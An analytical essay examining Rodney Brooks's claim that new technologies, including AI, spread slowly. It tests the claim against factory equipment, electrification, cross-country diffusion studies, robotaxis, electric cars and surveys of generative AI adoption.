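# Rodney Brooks on the speed of deployment: why new technology spreads slowly, and whether AI will

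## What did Brooks claim, and what makes deployment slow?

A new technology usually takes years or decades to spread from its first working version into common use. Economists call this spread diffusion and usually measure it by adoption, the share of people or firms that have started using the technology. Much of AI's effect on jobs and output depends on how fast it spreads. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people who forecast AI habitually expect it to spread far faster than it will. He listed this error last among seven "deadly sins" of prediction.

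Brooks is an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran the computer science and AI laboratory. He co-founded iRobot (maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner), the factory-robot maker Rethink Robotics and the warehouse-robot maker Robust.AI. He therefore knows firsthand how slowly customers adopt robots, and he has a business interest in how people judge the field.

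### The essay of 2017

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) describes seven habits of thought that Brooks blames for bad forecasts. He posted the essay on his blog on September 7, 2017, and *MIT Technology Review* published a version on October 6. Besides misjudging the speed of deployment, the sins include overestimating a technology's effect in the short run while underestimating it in the long run, treating an unfamiliar future technology as magic without limits, and inferring broad competence from one good performance. The other three are reading the full human meaning into words such as "learn" or "understand," assuming that fast improvement will continue exponentially, and imagining, as Hollywood does, that a single invention arrives in an otherwise unchanged world.

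Brooks attacked forecasts of four things: human-like general intelligence, a "singularity" in which AI improves itself without end, capable machines whose goals clash with human values, and machines that set out to destroy people. He marked the seventh sin as a source of error in all of these except the forecast of general intelligence. The exception makes sense, since someone could build such a machine long before many people used one. He thought people were probably underestimating AI's long-run effect, but he objected to how soon they expected it.

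Brooks begins his account of slow deployment with the one place where deployment is fast, the web. Companies such as Facebook release new features almost hourly and withdraw those that fail, with little loss. Changes to the parts that earn money, such as ad placement, have higher stakes and may come only on a scale of weeks. Such fast deployment is possible because the marginal cost of software, the cost of supplying one more copy, is close to zero. Software developers had grown used to this, and Brooks thought many AI researchers imagined that factories and supply chains were already digital enough to change in the same way.

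Each unit of hardware costs money, and an owner who has paid for a machine tends to keep it. Brooks wrote that many of the cars bought in 2017 would probably still be on the road in 2040. He lived in a building from 1904. The US Air Force was still flying the B-52H bomber, introduced in 1961, and expected to fly it until at least 2040. Its land-based nuclear missiles were all Minuteman IIIs, a type from 1970, and their launch system relied on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force retired the floppy disks in 2019, and in 2021 it ordered new engines meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s.

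The B-52 is a weaker example than it seems, because the Air Force has refitted the old airframe with new electronics and weapons many times. Long-lived equipment holds back an invention only when nobody can add the invention to it.

Brooks had most to say about factories, where he had spent years trying to sell robots. He regularly saw decades-old equipment there, including PCs running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. The owners saw no reason to change a computer that had done the same job reliably for more than twenty years.

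His most detailed case is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small, rugged computer that switches the motors and valves of a production line on and off. PLCs were introduced from 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, switches in which a current through a coil moves a contact. Half a century later, engineers still programmed PLCs as if they were wiring up relays. The "coil" was still the basic unit of a program, and the program imitated a network of 24-volt switches. Ethernet cables had replaced some of the wires, but each cable ran from one point to another, so the physical layout still determined which device controlled which. Changing that layout took weeks in most factories, because consultants had to work out the existing layout and design a new one before tradespeople could do the rewiring. One large manufacturer told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty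 years.

The PLC is stronger evidence for Brooks's argument than the bomber or the old PCs, because brand-new factories used it too. On the day he wrote, Brooks found Tesla advertising for PLC technicians at its plant in Fremont, California. A company building from scratch has no old machinery to wear out, so durability cannot explain the choice. But it still inherits a workforce trained on relay logic and suppliers whose machines come with PLCs inside.

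From cases he had seen or read about, Brooks concluded that almost every innovation in robotics and AI, including self-driving cars, takes decades to reach wide use. He gave no figures for how long a typical machine lasts or how long a typical invention takes to spread. Anyone who looks for old equipment will find some, but they won't find the equipment that owners replaced early. The cases establish that delays this long happen, and the PLC shows how, but they don't establish how common such delays are.

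### When replacing a working machine pays

Brooks wrote about marginal cost and capital costs, and economists have two other terms that fit what he described. The installed base is the equipment and software already in place, such as the cars on the road and the world's PLCs, which a new technology must replace or work with. Integration cost is what a user spends, beyond the purchase price, to make a new technology work with existing equipment, staff and procedures. It includes the consultants and the rewiring crews, the retraining of staff, and any production lost during the change.

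A simple rule from the economics of investment ties these together. A firm with a working machine should replace it when

yearly saving > (cost of capital + depreciation rate) × (purchase price + integration cost)

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on each dollar they put in. The depreciation rate is the share of its value that the investment loses in a year. Multiplied by the total outlay, the two rates give the yearly cost of owning the new machine, and that cost is the hurdle which the saving has to clear. What the firm once paid for the old machine appears nowhere, because the firm cannot get that money back. (In this simple form the rule leaves out taxes and assumes that the old machine has no resale value.)

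An example with invented figures shows how integration costs can decide whether a firm buys a new machine. The machine costs $100,000, the two rates add up to 15%, and the machine would save the firm $40,000 a year. If integration is free, the machine must save at least 15% of $100,000, or $15,000, a year, so the firm buys it. If integration costs $200,000, the same machine must save at least 15% of $300,000, or $45,000, a year, so the firm keeps what it has. The purchase stops being worthwhile when integration costs more than about $167,000.

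Now suppose integration costs $300,000. Even if the machine were free, the hurdle would be $45,000, so the firm would turn it down. Brooks's complaint about factory automation, that "You can not give away a good idea in this field," would be literally true with these figures.

The rule also explains some differences in speed that Brooks's examples leave out. A firm that is starting up or expanding has to buy a machine anyway, so it weighs only the difference between the new kind and the old kind. New technology should therefore spread sooner in growing industries than in settled ones, unless skills and suppliers tie newcomers to the old kind, as they seem to with PLCs. Rapid technical progress raises the yearly saving, but it also raises depreciation, since a machine bought this year loses value faster when a much better one is due next year. Rapid progress can therefore give a firm good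 reason to wait.

### How fast the American car fleet could change

The rule describes one owner. How fast a whole installed base changes depends on how quickly old units leave use and new ones enter it, and the figures for American cars are good enough to calculate this. Suppose every new car sold in the United States from today were driverless.

Experian's *Automotive Market Trends Report* (2026) counts 299.9 million light vehicles (cars, vans and light trucks) in use on June 30, 2026. Over the previous twelve months, owners registered 15.9 million new ones and 11.3 million went out of use. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts little change, with sales of 16.1 million in 2026.

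After one year, then, about 5% of the fleet would be driverless. Suppose also that these flows stay the same and that every vehicle leaving the road is conventional. After t years there would be 15.9t million driverless vehicles and 299.9 − 11.3t million conventional ones. The two numbers are equal when t is 299.9 divided by 27.2, or about 11 years. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives older figures of 289 million vehicles, 4.5% of them scrapped each year, and a little over 16 million new registrations, which put the halfway point at ten years. Both estimates are slightly too short, since crashes would also remove some driverless cars.

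The ages of the vehicles now on the road are a better guide to the later stages. According to Experian, 81.9% of the fleet belongs to the latest 20 model years and 91.7% to the latest 25. If owners go on keeping their cars as long as they do now, about the same shares of the fleet would be driverless after 20 and 25 years. One vehicle in twelve would still need a human driver in the early 2050s, although no new vehicle that needs one would have been sold since 2026. Owners may keep their cars even longer. *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026) quotes a Toyota executive who puts the average age of vehicles on American roads at a record 13 years and attributes this to many households asking whether they can afford to replace their cars.

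The same age figures can be used to check Brooks's claim that many cars bought in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040, when they will be 23 years old. Vehicles between 21 and 25 model years old make up 9.8% of today's fleet. That is about 29 million vehicles, or just under 6 million for each model year. Dealers sold between 16 and 17 million new vehicles in each of those years, so roughly a third have survived. That share is consistent with Brooks's "many," though it is well short of most.

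This arithmetic counts vehicles, but journeys could shift to driverless cars faster than the fleet is replaced. People drive new cars more than old ones, and one driverless taxi can serve many households whose own cars stay parked. Owners might also scrap working cars early if the saving were large enough to justify it.

Barnard (2026), in *The US Vehicle Fleet Turns Over One Vehicle at a Time*, gives a real example from the switch to electric vehicles of how large that would have to be. One of his readers keeps a 1995 Dodge Ram pickup going with occasional repairs. Ford hopes to sell an electric pickup for about $30,000 from 2027, and Barnard estimates that a truck at that price would save the reader about $2,600 a year in energy and maintenance. At the 15% rate used above, it would have to save $4,500 a year to justify replacing the Ram. Barnard suggests public support of $10,000 to $15,000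 for people who scrap such trucks. With $10,000, the required saving is still $3,000 a year, but with $15,000 it falls to $2,250, and replacing the Ram pays. Barnard points out that millions of owners make this decision separately, each with a different vehicle and a different repair bill.

### The restatement of 2026

Brooks has returned to the subject several times since 2017, and he has not always meant the same delay. In a short undated post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he traced what became of a paper he gave in March 1985 on how a moving robot could build a map of its surroundings. The robot's estimate of its own position drifts as it moves, but when it recognizes a place it has been before, it can correct both the estimate and the map. Hundreds of people worked on this idea over the next twenty years. It took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and cheap graphics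 processors, produced to meet demand from deep learning, have now made it usable at large scale. Despite the post's title, research took up most of that time, and for two decades customers had no finished product to adopt. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, was also writing about research when he claimed in November that all new technologies need decades of sustained effort to become practical.

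In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks distinguished research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of an economy. He blamed many wrong predictions on people who jump from one to another. A research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. After that there is often a gold rush, with major improvements on the same idea every six months or so. Hype moves even faster. By his account, no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents in mid-2025, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on a bus was about them.

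Brooks defined deployment at scale as the passage from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption. He said it typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale, and his examples include electrification, air travel and container shipping. It is therefore a mistake to see improvements every six months and expect the economy to change at that rate, because economic change on this scale takes about a human lifetime.

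The figure for software makes this a stronger claim than the one Brooks made in 2017. In the earlier essay, software spread quickly, and the cost of hardware explained why everything else was slow. By 2026 Brooks held that software was slow too, though he still granted that an extra copy costs nothing to make. He attributed the delay to users, because some firms wait to see how a new program works out for others and some do not want to change the way they do business. In terms of the replacement rule, the purchase price has dropped to almost nothing, and integration makes up nearly the whole cost. Facebook's hourly releases do not contradict this, because they go to existing users who don't have to change anything to receive them, unlike a firm that rebuilds its accounting around a new program.

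Brooks offered little evidence for the 20 years beyond the history of the Unix and Linux operating systems. He defined the period as starting with a well-engineered product, but he counted Unix from the beginning of its development and self-driving cars from a 1987 demonstration, which adds years of engineering to what he presented as slow adoption. A reader asked in the comments whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) might need ten years where the car had needed fifty. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that there was no reason to assume it. He cited no measurements of whether adoption has sped up over the past century, though economists have made them.

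## Do past technologies and Brooks's own forecasts bear him out?

Brooks counts electrification among the technologies that needed more than 50 years to reshape an economy, and economic historians have measured it closely. Paul David made the example famous in 1990 with his paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American companies had been buying computers for decades by then, but economists could find little gain in productivity. David replied that electric motors had seemed to add just as little around 1900, and that the gains came only after manufacturers redesigned their factories.

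### How factories took up electric power

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was working. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. The horsepower figures in the table come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

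| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 | 6.9 |

At first, factory owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could not remove the shafts altogether until every machine had its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings, since the structure no longer had to carry the shafting.

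Most of the gain came from that last step. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Under the replacement rule, a motor on its own saved too little, and the larger saving required a new factory. Electricity was also expensive until regional power companies cut their prices during the First World War.

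Steam engines' total horsepower grew even as electricity went from a twentieth of factory power to more than half. Manufacturers were expanding, and on balance they kept their steam engines and added electric motors. Steam capacity fell substantially only in the 1920s, by about 40%. This is good evidence for Brooks's point about old equipment, and it also suggests that electricity would have taken even longer to spread in an industry that was not growing.

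David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to other prices. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which also raised output. Even so, the dates fit Brooks's time scales well. Motors took 20 years to go from 5% to half of factory power, and they passed three quarters about 45 years after they were first used.

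### Newer technologies arrive sooner

One large and famous case cannot establish a typical delay. The best source for a typical figure is Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It measures the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, which averaged 45 years. That long average supports Brooks, but the lag varied a great deal and was shorter for newer technologies.

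In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by an average of 4.3 years for every ten years later it was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so computers did not start the trend. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend "cannot go on forever," since a lag cannot fall below zero.

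This record supports the reader of the August essay over Brooks, who had dismissed the idea of shorter cycles as the "this time is different" mistake. Lags have been shrinking for two hundred years, so a person can expect the next technology to arrive sooner than the last by extrapolating from the past, without assuming that the present is special. To reject that expectation, Brooks would have to explain why lags should stop shrinking.

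A better reply for Brooks is that a technology can arrive in a country long before it is widely used. Comin and Hobijn infer each lag from the shape of a country's growth curve, and they separate the date a technology arrives from how heavily people then use it. A country can get its first computers within 15 years and need another 30 to put them in most offices.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this work in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studying 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average adoption lag of 41 years. Developing countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as rich countries did. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for later inventions, even though their lags were shorter.

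The same study gives lags of 6 years for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Part of this difference comes from the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting 4G from the first laboratory work would have lengthened its lag by years. Also, the only post-1990 inventions in their sample are three generations of mobile network, and each could keep many of the previous one's masts and customers.

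Even so, the contrast is probably real, and there is a plausible reason for it. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN agency for patents and copyright, says that technologies that use existing infrastructure spread fast, while those that need a new network, such as charging stations, are delayed until it is built. So the speed-up is strongest where users already own most of what they need, and is likely to be much smaller for a technology that needs new roads, wires or buildings.

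### Self-driving cars since 1987

Brooks's favorite example is the self-driving car. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along a freeway for 20 kilometers at up to 90 kilometers an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with a computer steering nearly all the way, while researchers worked the pedals. Brooks wrote in 2017 that real deployment might take four to six decades from 1987, which means between 2027 and 2047.

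Car and technology executives were far more hopeful. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces twenty of their forecasts that he collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

This bad record is weaker evidence for the seventh sin than it looks, because the seventh sin concerns how fast a working technology spreads. The executives were wrong mainly because the cars could not yet drive without a person ready to take over. A better test is how driverless rides have spread since 2020, when Waymo, Google's self-driving company, opened them to the public in part of Phoenix.

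Waymo served five American cities at the end of 2025. By September 2, 2026, it served 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The newest were Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where it began by gradually admitting riders from a waiting list. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a car since October 14.

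Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The minimum figures for the ten largest fleets add up to 3,600. Brooks cites a similar estimate from August 2025 of about 1,800, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year.

The number of rides is less certain. Herger asks in his title whether Waymo gives 4 million a month, or about 920,000 a week. With 3,600 cars, each would have to complete a trip every 40 minutes around the clock, so either that figure is too high or the fleet is well above the 3,600 minimum. For comparison, China's Baidu said in autumn 2025 that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week.

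Doubling in a year is fast for a machine that costs as much as a car. But Waymo runs only about one in 80,000 of the roughly 300 million light vehicles in the United States. If its fleet kept doubling every year, it would reach 1% of that total in about 2036, well within Brooks's range of 2027 to 2047, though he never said what share would count as real deployment.

The obstacles so far have involved safety and had little to do with old equipment. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street, and GM closed it a year later. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

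San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025 exposed a problem that had not appeared with smaller fleets. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The failure is a good example of Brooks's long-standing argument that operating at scale is much harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers.

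### Electric cars and rockets

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. He marked most of them NET, for "no earlier than." He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts told him at the time that he was too pessimistic.

The actual share in 2025 was below 8.5%. It reached 10.5% in the third quarter, when buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit before it ended on September 30. Brooks now says he was "way too optimistic."

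Other countries have adopted the same technology much faster. Electric cars made up 89% of new cars in Norway in 2024, which Brooks attributes largely to taxes on gasoline cars. In China they were about half of new cars in 2025, although that count includes plug-in hybrids and Brooks's does not. Brooks concludes that the level of electrification "is a choice that a country makes."

That is a large concession, because if taxes and subsidies can explain the difference between 8% and 89%, the delay depends on policy as well as technology, and a forecaster who looks only at engineering and costs will miss much of what determines it. However, the Norwegian figure covers only new sales, and the mix of cars already on the road changes much more slowly.

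Brooks admits that he did not foresee how fast launches of the Falcon 9 rocket would grow. SpaceX had launched it 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, plus 11 launches of the larger Falcon Heavy. Brooks puts the growth at 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. His figure is for the cumulative total. Launches per year rose from 18 in 2017 to 165 in 2025, or about 32% a year, which is still remarkable for hardware.

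About half of those launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, mostly satellites for its Starlink internet service. The company did not have to wait for thousands of separate customers to change their plans, and it could reuse its boosters. Waymo has a similar advantage, because it owns its taxis and a rider needs only a phone. In both cases, one company pays nearly all the cost of integration and can decide on its own to do so, whereas the owners of Brooks's factories each had to make that decision separately.

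### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks judges that his forecasts "held up pretty well," though he was a little too optimistic overall. But a NET forecast can fail only if the event comes early, and it counts as right even if the event never comes. Of the 18 forecasts in his table on cars, 17 set only an earliest date or say that something will not happen before 2050. The executives had forecast that things would happen by a certain year, so every delay counted against them and in favor of Brooks.

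Some of his correct forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how fast technology spreads. He forecast that no major city would reserve a substantial area for driverless cars before 2027, and hardly any city has considered it. He also expected people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. Brooks now thinks those dates are "wildly optimistic." He still expects to mark both forecasts "not wrong," but so could someone who had forecast "no earlier than 2020."

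Brooks's riskiest forecast was that a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with free choice of where to get in and out, would come no earlier than 2032. In his January 2025 update, he reported that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this," eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count the forecast as a miss, but introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing," for things that seem to have happened but differ from what people had promised.

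His reason is that the cars still depend on customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. In 2018 the companies were promising cars that needed none of these workers. The promised profits also depended on saving drivers' wages, and paying remote staff uses up part of that saving. Brooks adds that Waymo's cars are still less flexible than human drivers about where they stop, and often fail to drop him at his house.

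The objection is that the forecast did not mention remote staff. It described a taxi with no driver that takes people where they choose, and Brooks explained in 2018 that he meant the service Uber and ordinary taxis already provided. Passengers in San Francisco can now buy nearly that. Most technologies in wide use need support staff, and elevators count as deployed even though a technician has to come when one gets stuck. The economics depend on how many cars each remote worker can look after. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need remote help, and Brooks reports only a belief that it happens every few miles.

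His reason would be persuasive if the question were whether Waymo has removed human labor from driving. But his forecast of how fast driverless taxis would reach the public was about eight years too pessimistic, if we set aside the complaint about drop-off points.

Brooks has since dropped the strict definition for a related forecast, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote operators toward that forecast, because "the world has changed out from under me." He deserves some credit for making the forecast easier to prove wrong, but he gives up nothing by doing so, since he is confident that Waymo will fall short anyway. If he applied the looser definition to the forecast for 2032, he would have to mark it wrong.

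Brooks will probably be right that Waymo won't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, though by a smaller margin than he expected. He predicted that it would reach ten cities in 2026 and argued that it could not then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had already reached 14 by September 2026, after adding nine in the first eight months of the year. It would need to add 36 more by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

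Forecasts with both an earliest and a latest date are a fairer test, but Brooks made only a few. He expected a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts the large language models behind today's chatbots as fulfilling this forecast, and says he was lucky with the date. But he scored himself generously, because these models are a form of deep learning.

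His forecasts about space are easier to check. He predicted that the next launch of people into orbit on an American rocket would come between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020. He expected a second company to follow by 2022, but Boeing didn't do so until 2024. He also expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic has not flown since June 2024, while it builds new vehicles, and Blue Origin paused its flights in January 2026 to work on a Moon lander. Both missed forecasts were too early, even though Brooks had set out to correct for other people's optimism. They support his view of how forecasters go wrong, but each outcome depended on the decisions of one or two companies.

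## Has generative AI spread slowly?

Generative AI spreads as millions of people and firms each decide to use it, whereas one company can decide how many robotaxis or rockets to build. How fast it has spread depends on the measure. Most working-age Americans now use it, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. A much smaller share of firms have built it into their work, and most executives report no effect on productivity so far.

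### How many people use it

Since August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have regularly surveyed Americans online about generative AI. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), each wave has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64 from a commercial panel of people willing to take surveys. The economists recruit them to match the population in age, sex, education, income and region, and weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. People who volunteer for online surveys may still be unusually comfortable with new software, but the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that chose addresses at random and included people without internet access.

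The share of people who report using generative AI, at work or elsewhere, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The share of employed adults who use it for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, according to their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

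Other surveys give somewhat lower figures. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with the 43% that Bick and colleagues found. Pew asked only about chatbots and included people over 64, which probably explains part of the gap. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that Pew's figure for all adults was 49%, up from 33% in 2024. Surveys also differ on the trend, and one cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that use at work had fallen.

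A user in these surveys may use generative AI very little. According to the Stanford page, only a quarter of users use it every day, though nearly 90% use it every week. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that it assisted between 1% and 7% of all American work hours in late 2024.

### When to start the clock

The same article compares generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. Generative AI spread faster than either. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), an early version of the survey found that nearly 40% of working-age adults had used it by August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC after three.

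In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), Esposito and Zhang of the AI company micro1 start from the first usable product instead. They date generative AI from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The table shows how long each technology took to reach roughly 40 to 45% of adults or households. The middle column uses Esposito and Zhang's start dates, and the last column counts from the first mass-market product.

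| Technology | Years from first usable product | Years from first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 5 to 6 (GPT-2, 2019) | about 2 (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| Internet | 5 (commercial opening, 1995) | 5 (the same event) |
| Personal computer | 22 (first mass-produced models, 1977) | 18 (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Electric service | 26 (Niagara power line, 1896) | not available |

Generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet counting from the earlier date, and more than twice as fast counting from the later one. Esposito and Zhang find that 45% of employed adults were using generative AI at work seven years after GPT-2. The internet took about as long to reach that level, and the PC took 16 years.

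GPT-2 is a questionable starting point. It could continue a passage of text, but few people outside AI research ever used it, whereas anyone with the money could buy an Apple II in 1977. Starting with ChatGPT, however, is too late, because it leaves out years that engineers spent turning a research result into a product. The comparison with the PC holds from either starting point. A household that wanted a PC had to buy an expensive machine, but ChatGPT's first users already owned the phone or laptop they needed and could try it for free.

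### How far firms have built it in

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, each one every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services." The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. The Bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions," which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails, and the share jumped to about 17% because of the new wording. Under the new question, the share has since grown to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

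Use varies widely between firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 21.1% of those with five to nine. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Later figures may be harder to compare because the Bureau changed its wording to comply with an executive order. Since October 19, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)."

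Almost half of workers use generative AI even though only a quarter of firms use any AI, partly because most firms are small. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Employees can also use a chatbot for their own tasks even if their firm hasn't adopted AI. Firms that had adopted AI usually made only limited use of it, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

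Bick and colleagues found the same partial adoption when they looked at individual tasks. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which of those involved generative AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. No task had more than 70% of workers using it. People who do nearly identical work therefore often differ in whether they use it.

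Clerical workers used generative AI less than researchers had predicted from the content of their jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules may be limiting their use. They also found that people with more experience of generative AI used it for more tasks. Learning to use it may be a one-time effort, in which case workers should keep finding more uses for it even if the technology doesn't improve.

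At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they expected. TechInformed describes a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their expectations were about right. The early overestimate is a small example of Brooks's seventh sin, and firms seem to have corrected it within about two years.

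The differences between countries are larger still. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America are far lower. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, also publishes data on who uses them and for what, but the data cover only its own customers. Bick and colleagues point out that chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft exclude people who don't use AI and usually don't show the user's occupation. The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61% of use in those records, but only 22% in the researchers' own survey.

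### Why output can fall before it rises

Many firms that use AI have seen no benefit yet. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their survey, 69% of firms used AI, a far higher share than in the Census survey, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

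McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation from manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Working with the Census Bureau, they studied a large sample of plants in 2021 and a separate panel of about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2017. Their data predate ChatGPT, and the AI they studied inspected products, scheduled production or forecast when machines would need maintenance. About 23% of plants used at least one such kind of AI in 2021.

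They scored each plant on how heavily it used AI and compared the scores with productivity (output relative to the labor, equipment and materials used). A plant that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between plants, was 1.33% less productive. This loss appeared only after they allowed for differences in size, management and equipment, because plants that choose AI tend to be well run already. When they followed firms over time, they found a loss of about 2%.

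A third method gave an estimated productivity loss of 44%. McElheran and colleagues needed a factor that affected whether a plant used AI but didn't affect its productivity in any other way, and they chose whether the plant's manager reported a lack of AI expertise. The estimate applies only to the plants whose decision depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The estimate changed so much between versions that it is a poor guide to the size of the loss, but all three methods showed that productivity fell.

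The losses did not last for everyone. Firms that used AI by 2017 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per worker over the next four years than firms that did not. That comparison covers only firms still operating in 2021, so it leaves out any that AI helped put out of business. McElheran and colleagues also do not know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they cannot say how long the losses lasted.

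Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity over time dips and then climbs above where it began. One explanation is that when a firm spends time redesigning its work, the statistics do not count that investment as output. McElheran and colleagues also found signs of real disruption. Plants that took up AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Productivity fell most at older plants, many of which gave up routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. Losing these routines could account for roughly half of the older plants' fall in productivity.

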